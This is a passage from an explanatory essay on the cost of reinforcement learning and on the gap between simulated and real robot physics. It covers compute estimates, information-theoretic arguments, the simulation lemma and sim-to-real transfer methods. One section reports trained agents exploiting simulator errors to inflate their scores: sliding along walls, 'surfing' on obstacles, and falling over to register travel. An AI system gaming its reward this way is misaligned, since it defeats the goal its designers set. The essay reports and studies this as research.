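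This helps to explain why trial and error works so well on language models and worked so slowly on untrained networks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a 2026 essay discussed below, notes that older agents needed millions of hours of play to learn simple games that a person learns in minutes. The person already knows how to see and act, and so has little left to learn. A language model that needs only eight attempts also relies on a vast amount of earlier learning, from training on a large share of what people have written.

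### What the famous game players cost

Three well-known projects show what large-scale trial and error cost between 2017 and 2019.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing about 44 million games against itself. This took nine hours, with 5,000 specialized processors generating the games. A person who played one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

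AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, learned the strategy game *StarCraft II*. In the version DeepMind announced in January 2019, each agent in a league of competitors played up to 200 years of games in fourteen days on sixteen processors. At ten minutes a game, 200 years is about ten million games.

OpenAI Five learned the team game *Dota 2*. OpenAI reported that it had played about 45,000 years of games over ten months by the time it beat the world champions in April 2019. That would be roughly 500 million games if each lasted 45 minutes. The training took about 800 petaflop/s-days, or 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

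Even at this scale, all of these agents had something to guide their search. OpenAI Five had a shaped reward, which rewarded intermediate achievements as well as winning. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. AlphaZero had neither, but it could use the exact rules to look ahead, and its opponent was always about as good as itself. An agent that wins about half its games gets plenty of information from an all-or-nothing reward, but a robot that has to open a jar has no opponent that starts out weak and improves alongside it.

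### What language models spend now

Companies have quickly increased the computation they use for trial and error, though from a low base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining computation. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

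Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what such spending buys. They found that the share of the eventual improvement achieved after an amount of computation C follows a curve that levels off:

$$\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

C_mid is the computation needed for half of the improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

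On this account, more attempts eventually stop helping, although better methods can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation both fitted its training runs well, so the ceiling itself is uncertain. It also found that each round of training took more computation as the model's attempts grew longer.

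### One bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that wasted attempts are only part of the problem, because a model learns very little even from a useful one. He measures this in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text and is then shown the actual token. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, so a token can provide at most that much information. Once the model predicts well, a token provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that long frontier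 tasks in 2025 took a million tokens per attempt, so each token would provide around a millionth as much information as in pretraining.

Even one bit is the best case, since it requires the model to succeed half the time. With success probability p, the average information per attempt is:

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average. Turing had a similar concern about teaching by reward and punishment alone.

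Ord acknowledges that both figures are upper limits on learning. He also notes that partial credit could supply more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract much more. He adds that some bits are worth more than others, since knowing whether you succeeded at your task is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds its reply on this last point. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and sometimes in as few as ten, which would be very strange if only the number of bits mattered. According to the paper, pretraining supplies a great deal of information about predicting text, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern the task itself. As evidence,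 it says that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits.

The reply is convincing about why the method works on language models. But it concedes the point that matters most for a simulated childhood, which is that reinforcement learning can change a pretrained model only slightly and could not teach a language from scratch.

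Ord hypothesizes that the method succeeds by building deep skill in the tasks practised, without broad ability. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at the games they practised, but practising one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects language models to improve most in the areas where companies train them by trial and error, with less of the unplanned improvement elsewhere that pretraining brought. If he is right, rewarding many skills separately is less likely to produce general competence.

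However, the one-bit limit applies only to the reward. A robot that fails to open a jar has still seen and felt a lot during the attempt. If it also learned to predict what it would see and feel next, the same failure could teach it far more than one bit. Children presumably learn a lot this way. A simulator could supply this kind of information too, but the agent would also learn any mistakes in the simulator's physics.

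Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* also compares extra training with extra thinking time. Using OpenAI's published results, Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, agrees that extra thinking time is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve. But it objects that the data are thin and that training has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it couldn't have done with any amount of thinking time.

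### The cost of repeating evolution

If learning within one lifetime depends on a good starting point, one could also search for that starting point by trial and error. Evolution did this once, and some forecasters treat the total computation it took as an upper limit on what building a capable machine could require.

The best-known estimate is from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI explains what each one measures, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives her figures for all but the evolution anchor:

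| Anchor | What it measures | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain from birth to age 32 | about 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets quick feedback | about 10³² |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with slower feedback | about 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | about 10³⁷ |
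| Evolution | All animals since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor is the closest to the idea of a simulated childhood. It allows about 10²⁸ operations, about 150,000 times what OpenAI Five used. Spread over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁹ operations per second. A common estimate for the brain is around 10¹⁵ per second, so the anchor leaves room for a machine that learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a child. Even so, Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. A child begins with what evolution has already supplied, and the anchor doesn't count the computation that took.

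The three middle rows differ in *horizon length*, which Cotra uses to mean the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. If training requires a million such comparisons, the total is less than two weeks of experience at one second each, but a million years at one year each. A robot can find out almost at once whether a new way of placing its foot was a mistake, but it might need years to find out whether it was a mistake to treat a friend differently.

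Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes a later review that concluded Cotra had underestimated how fast *effective compute* would grow. Effective compute combines spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Its faster growth brings all the anchors closer in time, but doesn't show which of them is right.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already used a different method to estimate the computation needed to simulate evolution. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. Simulating these through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second with a very simple model of a neuron. Their full range, which allows for cruder and more detailed models, runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a century of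 progress at the rate they assumed would barely have reached the bottom of the range.

An engineer could produce intelligence more efficiently than natural selection, which had no such goal and favored many other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say the gain in efficiency could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. That uncertainty makes the estimate of little use for predicting a date.

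Cotra's figure is not a secure upper limit either, since it covers the animals' brains but not their surroundings. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a programmer would have to simulate one. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises this objection, arguing that such an environment would take far more computation to run than a store of text or an Atari game. Shulman and Bostrom think that a much simpler environment, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature. Nobody has shown which environment would be sufficient. Using robots in the real world would remove the need for a simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating the important steps might then take millions of years.

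Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show how likely it is to produce intelligence. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on just one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In that case, an engineer who reran Earth's history once would almost certainly get no intelligent animals, and might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get any.

How worrying this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers. Every observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so our being here gives no evidence about how often it fails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. This very strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless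 of what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find this objectionable.

Biology can still provide some evidence under the self-sampling assumption, because our existence requires intelligence to have evolved only once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from our ancestors. So the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably didn't need extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited a nervous system that evolved only once, among their shared ancestors, and no other lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence. Either of those steps could have been far harder than it looks.

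## Where simulated physics departs from real physics

Each attempt directly teaches the agent how the simulator behaves, however easy the attempt is to run. A robot could practise pouring tea a million times, but if the simulated tea moved like dry sand, the robot would learn the motions for pouring sand.

### The gaps as formulas

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap mainly into two parts. The *dynamics gap* is the error in predicting what happens next:

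$$G_{\mathrm{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathrm{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the world and a is the robot's action. T_real gives the probability of each possible next state in reality, and T_sim gives the simulator's probabilities for the same states. D is any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and 𝔼 averages this difference over the states and actions that occur in reality. Suppose a robot pushes a mug. On a real table the mug slides between 8 and 12 centimetres, depending on crumbs on the surface, while the simulator always predicts 15. This push adds to the gap.

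The *perception gap* is the same thing for sensors:

$$G_{\mathrm{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathrm{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

O gives the probability of each sensor reading when the world is in state s. If a real camera records glare on the mug and the simulated camera never does, the perception gap grows even if the simulated mug slides exactly as the real one does.

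The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy π:

$$G_{\mathrm{perf}}=\left|J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

J is the expected total reward that training tries to raise, calculated once in the simulator and once in reality.

The first two formulas average only over what happens in reality. If real robots never wedge a foot into a corner at an odd angle, a simulator can get the physics of that situation badly wrong and still have a small dynamics gap, even though a policy may well try it during training.

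### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large the performance gap can be if the simulator's error at each step is small. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left|V_{\mathrm{real}}-V_{\mathrm{sim}}\right|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

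V is a policy's expected total discounted reward from a given starting state, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any one step. ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next state, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. If the simulator assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next state, ε_T is 0.02, because the sum includes that 1% twice, once for the state that should have it and once for the state that does.

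The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the total, which is 100 if γ is 0.99. The physics term contains the square of the horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles the damage an error in the reward can do, but roughly quadruples the damage from an error in the physics. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that reward errors are less serious than physics errors.

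With 1% of the probability misplaced and γ at 0.99, the lemma allows a gap of 99 points, when the most that any policy can earn is 100. It guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof is too pessimistic, because it counts another misplaced 1% at every step even after all the probability has gone astray. They instead track how much of the simulated future still overlaps with the real one. After t steps, the overlap is at least:

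$$\left(1-\frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^{t}$$

So if a run has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the region that the simulator models well, about 37% of runs are still inside it after 100 steps and 13% after 200. Using the overlap, Lobel and Parr prove a better bound:

$$\left|V_{\mathrm{real}}-V_{\mathrm{sim}}\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma\left(1-\epsilon_T/2\right)}$$

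With the same numbers, and no error in the reward, the gap is now at most about 50 points out of 100, which is still large. No proof can lower this limit without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr describe two worlds with exactly this gap. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore concludes that further progress has to come from fitting simulators to data in a different way.

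The worst case, then, is a world in which the first departure from the conditions the simulator models well is permanent. A robot that stumbles and regains its balance returns to those conditions, so its errors don't accumulate in this way, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the break.

The bound is also poor for calculating a real robot's performance gap, because it ignores how far a wrong prediction is from the real outcome. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a foot will land one millimetre from where it really lands, it assigns zero probability to the real outcome, and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. The lemma also assumes that the agent knows the true state, so it leaves out errors caused by bad cameras. The bound is most useful for describing how errors compound.

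### What simulators get wrong

For any robot that touches things, contact is the largest source of error in simulated physics. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. To save time, simulators usually reduce a contact to a few points, or put an imaginary spring between the surfaces, and use a simplified rule for when they slip. They also replace complicated shapes with simple ones when checking for collisions. A mug treated as a plain cylinder, for example, has no handle to put a finger through. Aljalbout and colleagues say these simplifications can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that fail because the object slips. Even a good contact model needs values for friction and mass, which are hard to measure and may change over time.

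Most robot simulators treat the robot and everything around it as rigid, and a policy trained only on rigid objects may behave oddly with a cushion. Air and water are also hard to simulate because turbulence is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. No model can reproduce a particular gust of wind, although one might get typical gusts about right.

The simulator also has to divide time into steps. At 240 steps a second, a hand moving at five metres a second travels about two centimetres between one calculation and the next, so it can be well inside a table before the program detects the collision. The simplest way of calculating motion treats speed as constant during each step. With this method, a simulated weight bouncing on a spring gains a little energy at every step and bounces higher and higher. Better methods and shorter steps reduce such errors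 but require more computation for each simulated second. Even small errors can build up over a long task.

Simulators also tend to idealize motors. A typical simulated motor immediately produces exactly the force the policy commands, while a real one takes time to respond, has some play in its gears, and may not move at all for very small commands. Several layers of software and electronics usually sit between the policy and the real motor, and they filter, cap and delay the commands. Manufacturers often keep these layers secret, so nobody else can simulate them properly. As a result, a robot running a policy trained in simulation may move jerkily or late, especially at high speed, and tremble during very fine movements.

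A simulated robot also tends to have a perfect battery and brand-new parts. In a real robot, the voltage drops when several motors draw high current at once, which reduces the maximum force they can produce, so a robot that jumps a gap in simulation might fall short in reality. Gears also wear out and motors heat up, so a policy that works at first can gradually get worse.

Basic simulated cameras leave out lens flare and *rolling shutter*, a distortion that occurs because many cameras record an image row by row while the robot is moving. Simulated depth sensors, which measure the distance to each point in view, often leave out interference from ambient light and the gaps in real readings at the edges of objects. Simulators often add random noise to compensate, but real noise follows patterns. For example, a depth sensor is typically less accurate at long range and on certain surfaces. A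 policy that has learned to average out random errors may fail when every reading is wrong in the same direction.

*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports several of these problems in moving a search program from simulation to Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. The robot had to find objects such as a fridge or a backpack on a floor of a university building, and it succeeded in 45% of 66 trials, compared with 54% in simulation. An operator twice had to stop it from walking into a glass wall. Motion blur and rolling shutter made the program miss things as large as wheelie bins until the team lowered the program's threshold for recognizing an object. The camera's usable depth range was three metres, compared with five in simulation.

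The two percentages are not directly comparable because the real trials included small objects that the simulated ones left out, such as a whiteboard marker that the robot never found. With only 66 trials, chance could also explain a difference of this size. The individual failures are more informative, because a better simulation of glass would have revealed at least one of them in advance.

Simulated people are probably less realistic than simulated glass, and simulators learned from data make mistakes of their own. Each topic raises enough questions to need separate treatment.

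### Policies that exploit the errors

The bouncing gait that gains energy from a faulty floor was an invented example, but real policies have learned to exploit simulator errors too.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found an example in Habitat, a popular simulator of building interiors. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle at an angle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Many video games work this way because it makes them smoother to control. Agents learned to push into walls and slide around corners. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line from start to end, even if the line went through a wall, so the agents recorded routes shorter than the shortest possible route. A real robot's bumpers force it to stop on contact, and these policies failed disastrously on real robots.

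Kadian and colleagues mention two other well-known cases. In an OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek exploited the physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles. In an older experiment, researchers tried to evolve creatures that could travel, but got tall ones that fell over and somersaulted.

The surfing agents and the wall-sliders needed physics that doesn't exist, but the tall creatures simply fell over, as a real tower would. A more accurate simulator would not have helped with the tall creatures, because the problem was how the experimenters scored travel.

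Some exploits are harder to spot because they don't look physically impossible. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hammer a nail but held the hammer awkwardly, in a way that probably wouldn't work in reality. This was partly because the simulator didn't model friction perfectly.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

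Reinforcement learning in simulation has taught robots to walk, but nobody has had comparable success with hands. Nearly every company that makes a humanoid robot now uses this method to teach it to walk, according to Understanding AI. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated training, a model from the robotics company Skild could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawed its legs in half.

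Walking transfers well from simulation to reality in large part because a footstep barely changes the floor. The robot needs to know little about the floor beyond whether it is slippery. The most complicated object in the simulation is the robot itself, which engineers can weigh and measure. Walking is also repetitive, so each step gives the robot a chance to correct a bad one and return to a posture that the simulator models well.

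A hammer shifts in the hand with every blow, and how far it shifts depends on the grip, the handle and the nail. A rope can take an enormous number of shapes, and pulling one end moves most of the rope. The liquid in a full glass moves when the robot does, and the robot can't correct a spill with its next step. These tasks come much closer than walking does to the worst case of the simulation lemma, in which one departure from the prediction is permanent. Walking would presumably become harder in the same way if the ground gave way at each step, as deep mud does.

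*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, adds that a hand usually touches an object at many points at once, and that objects vary much more than floors in softness and other properties. A policy controlling a hand also has to combine touch, joint positions, forces and vision, while many walking policies run without a camera.

Handling tasks are also harder to learn in the first place. The simulated hand in the hammer experiment never learned when it was rewarded only for success, and perfect physics would not have helped it get started. It needed 50 hours of training with a shaped reward. After 25 human demonstrations, it needed only about six hours and had a better grip.

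Experts disagree about how far the gap between simulation and reality can be narrowed. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that his team had bet that enough variety in simulation would overcome it. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 different environments, and a real robot then managed several tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate. The team left out tasks that involve inserting one part into another, as well as cloth, rope, food and liquids, and described these as an open challenge. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, is also optimistic about variety, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed are not.

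### Brooks's argument about touch

The best-known pessimist is Rodney Brooks, who was warning about simulated robots in the early 1990s. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that current humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well, however much companies spend on training them. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work within decades.

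His argument starts with the training data. Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan to train robots largely on videos of people using their hands, which show where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or what they felt. Recordings of people steering robots by remote control contain at most a little crude information about force. He puts the number of light-touch receptors in a single human hand at about 17,000 (Fortune, 2025).

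Brooks argues that people chose the inputs even in speech recognition, image labelling and language, where learning from huge amounts of data has repeatedly beaten clever engineering. Speech recognizers, for example, normally learn from a signal that engineers have divided into frequency bands, not from raw sound. The methods for dividing it were first developed to find out what telephone listeners need to hear. On this view, a learning system can't discover what its inputs leave out, and the inputs used to train robot hands leave out touch.

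Brooks is open about his commercial interest, since his company sells warehouse robots on wheels. His argument is mainly about training on video, not simulation, but it also applies to any simulator that lacks a good model of touch. It applies even more strongly there, because an engineer has to understand a sensation before simulating it. The argument is weaker as a prediction about decades, because Brooks shows that something is missing from the data, but not that it is hard to add or that every useful task needs it.

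ByteDance's result is some of the best evidence against him. The group trained control policies for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, and the policies then worked on the real hand with no further training. The hand could hold an object with whatever force a user asked for and turn an object around in its fingers. ByteDance believes nobody had previously transferred controllable grip force to a multi-fingered hand in this way.

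The group addressed each gap separately. Simulating how a soft fingertip deforms is too slow for millions of attempts, so the program covers each simulated finger with many virtual touch points and calculates only how far each one is from the object. The real hand has no sensors for the force in its joints, so the group worked out how that force relates to the electric current in each motor. They also varied the simulated motors' imperfections during training, one of several techniques engineers use to transfer skills from simulation to reality.

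This partly supports Brooks, since the hand succeeded because the group gave it touch and force. But it also suggests that a crude imitation of touch is more useful than he would expect. Earlier projects had already turned objects in a robot hand using sensors that only detect whether there is contact. Still, two skills do not amount to general dexterity. Brooks points out that robot hands have often done one task well on video without being able to do much else, and he endorses a list of tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

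### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Someone choosing between two policies may not need the simulator to get either score right, as long as the policy that does better in simulation also does better in reality. Kadian and colleagues proposed measuring this with the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

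Here x_i is the score of policy i in simulation, y_i is its score in reality, and the bars mark averages over all the policies. A value near 1 means simulated scores predict real ones well, and a value near 0 means they don't predict them. Constant differences don't affect the coefficient, so it would still be 1 if every policy scored exactly twenty points lower in reality.

To test the Habitat simulator, Kadian and colleagues put cardboard obstacles in a room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat. They then ran nine policies over the same routes in the real and simulated rooms, for 810 runs in all. The real half took 40.5 hours, and the simulated half took less than a minute.

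With simulator settings close to those of a 2019 research competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success on real robots was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real results varied widely, so the competition's ranking might have been different on real robots. The correlation was 0.603 for a score that also accounts for how direct the route was.

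The team then searched for better settings. Turning off the sliding, with no random noise in the robot's movements, raised the two correlations to 0.844 and 0.875. The simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine. This is a large improvement from a small change, but it is probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies on which they reported the result. Simulation and reality might agree less closely for new policies in a new building.

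More recent tests have produced high correlations for robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real attempts to pick things up. It included fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and those estimates were less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

These numbers should be read with some caution because, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, the Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. If five policies all succeed between 70% and 72% of the time, a few lucky trials can make the correlation very high or very low. The paper recommends checking whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly, and penalizing it more for swapping two policies whose real success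 rates are far apart. *MolmoSpaces* does report a rank correlation of 0.98, which is even higher.

A simulator that is good enough for testing may not be good enough for training. A test runs a finished policy, but training keeps changing the policy in whatever way raises its score, so the policy may end up relying on a simulator error that none of the tested policies encountered.

When real tests are too expensive or dangerous, engineers can use the *offline replay error*. They take a recording of a real robot, send the same commands to the simulated robot, and measure how far the two drift apart:

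$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\mathrm{sim}}-s_t^{\mathrm{real}}\right\|^2$$

T is the number of steps, and the two states at step t might be lists of joint angles and object positions. Replaying the recorded commands in simulation takes very little effort, but it is a harsh test because the simulated robot can't react to anything. A walking robot might fall over within a few steps of a replay, even though its policy would have corrected the problem. A large replay error is therefore good evidence of a large reality gap but weaker evidence of a large performance gap.

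*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to diagnose single failures. The robot plans with a model trained on simulated data to predict the likely result of each action. When an action fails in reality, the program rebuilds the scene in simulation and tries the action again. If the result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the learned model was wrong, so more simulated practice should help. If the result differs, the simulator doesn't match reality, and more practice in it may reinforce the mistake.

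### When a cruder simulator works better

Making simulators more realistic to reduce these errors can worsen transfer to reality. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found this in tests of robots that navigate through buildings.

Researchers trained policies for three four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation. The realistic kind calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. The crude kind skipped the leg movements and, once a second, moved the robot directly to where its chosen speed and direction would have taken it, unless something was in the way.

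The policies from the crude simulation did better overall, even in tests that simulated the legs in full. For the A1 robot, policies trained in the crude version of the iGibson simulator succeeded in 62% of these tests, compared with 24% for those trained in the realistic version. Truong and colleagues then tried policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby. The policy from the crude simulation completed all five routes, while those from the realistic simulation each completed between one and three. Five routes is a very small sample, but the simulated tests covered 1,100.

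One explanation is speed, since the crude simulation gave the policies ten times as much experience in less than half the time. The other is that the realistic simulation gave them more errors to learn. A policy trained with realistic legs in Habitat succeeded 50% of the time there but only 22% in iGibson, although both use the same physics engine. A policy that does so much worse in such a similar simulator is unlikely to do well in an office lobby.

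This crude simulation worked only because Boston Dynamics supplies software that turns a desired speed and direction into leg movements for the real Spot. The simulation could therefore leave out the legs, but it could not have taught a robot to walk. Similarly, a simulation of hammering would need to include the hammer.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe similar results from research on robots that plan with a model. Models that were accurate mainly in the situations that lead to high reward worked better than models that were equally accurate in all situations. In another project, choosing the simulator's physical settings by how well the robot then performed worked better than choosing the most likely true values.

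## How skills are carried from simulation to real robots

Engineers can deal with a simulator's errors by making the simulator more accurate or by training a policy that still works when the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues call these reducing the gap and overcoming it, and their recipe for a new project uses both. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) say in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that improving the simulator is cumbersome and often impossible, while a policy that tolerates errors may perform less well. For example, a robot that walks as if any floor might be icy will be slow on carpet.

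### Measuring the robot

*System identification* means choosing the simulator's settings so that it reproduces recordings of the real robot. An engineer weighs and measures the parts, sends the robot a series of commands and records how it moves. A program then sends the same commands to the simulator and searches for the settings that make the two movements match most closely:

$$\hat{\xi}=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\mathrm{sim}}(\xi)-s_t^{\mathrm{real}}\right\|^2$$

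Here ξ stands for settings such as masses and friction, and s_t is the robot's state at step t. The sum is the offline replay error again, now used to correct the simulator rather than to judge it.

Several combinations of simulator settings may fit one recording equally well. A leg may swing slowly because it is heavy or because its motor is weak, and the difference will matter when the robot lands from a jump. A recording also covers only the movements the robot made, and a newly trained policy may move differently. Many projects therefore repeat a cycle of running each new policy on the real robot, fitting the simulator to the new recordings and training again.

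Changing a simulator's settings cannot make up for physical effects that its equations leave out. A simulator that treats fingertips as rigid will never show a fingertip squashing against a mug, whatever friction value it uses.

### Learning what the equations leave out

In that case, engineers can train a second model to predict the simulator's mistakes and add its prediction to the simulator's own:

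$$s_{t+1}=f_{\mathrm{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

The function f_sim is the ordinary simulator, and r_φ is the learned correction, or *residual*, which engineers fit to the differences between simulated and real recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for the air around a fast drone and for a soft robot arm driven by air pressure. Other projects correct the command instead. The policy specifies a movement, and a learned model predicts the command that will produce it on the real machine.

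Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the simulator's model of the robot's actuators with a neural network. Their robot, ANYmal, has four legs and is the size of a medium dog, with a spring between the motor and the joint in each of its twelve actuators. Standard equations describe its body well because its legs are stiff and its bearings are good. But nobody had managed to write accurate equations for the actuators, whose response depends on the springs and on several layers of software. The team recorded commands and the resulting forces on the physical robot, then trained the network to predict the forces from the commands. The simulator used this network for all twelve joints.

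Hwangbo and colleagues trained each policy for at most eleven hours on one personal computer. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, so each policy had at most about fifteen months of simulated experience. They then ran the policies on the robot, ANYmal, with no further training. When told to walk at a given speed, ANYmal was off by 2.2% on average, which they report as 1.1% higher than in simulation. It also ran 25% faster than its previous record, and another policy could get it back on its feet after a fall. A five-minute joystick test produced no failures. Later policies for the same family of robots, described in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), chose among several learned skills to cross an obstacle course and could climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

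The racing drone Swift relied on corrections even more specific to its circumstances. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, prepared it for one indoor track like this:

1. They trained a policy in an ordinary simulator.
2. They flew the real drone around the track with this policy, while cameras in the room measured its exact position.
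3. They compared the flights with the simulator's predictions and fitted two corrections, one for how the drone moved and one for its mistakes in estimating its own position.
4. They put both corrections into the simulator and continued training there.

The correction for movement looks up the most similar moments in the recorded flights and averages the simulator's errors at those moments. The errors in estimating position varied more from lap to lap, so the correction for position produces a range of plausible errors instead of a single value.

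Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest race was half a second faster than any pilot's. Swift could sense its own acceleration and reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, but the pilots' cameras captured four times as many frames a second.

This is probably the most impressive result in the field, but it is narrow. The corrections describe one drone on one track, and Swift's vision could fail if the lighting changed. Swift lost ten races, four after hitting the opponent's drone, which the policy could not perceive, and four after hitting a gate. The human pilots could keep racing after a full-speed crash if their drone still flew, but Swift was never trained to do this.

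### Rebuilding a real room

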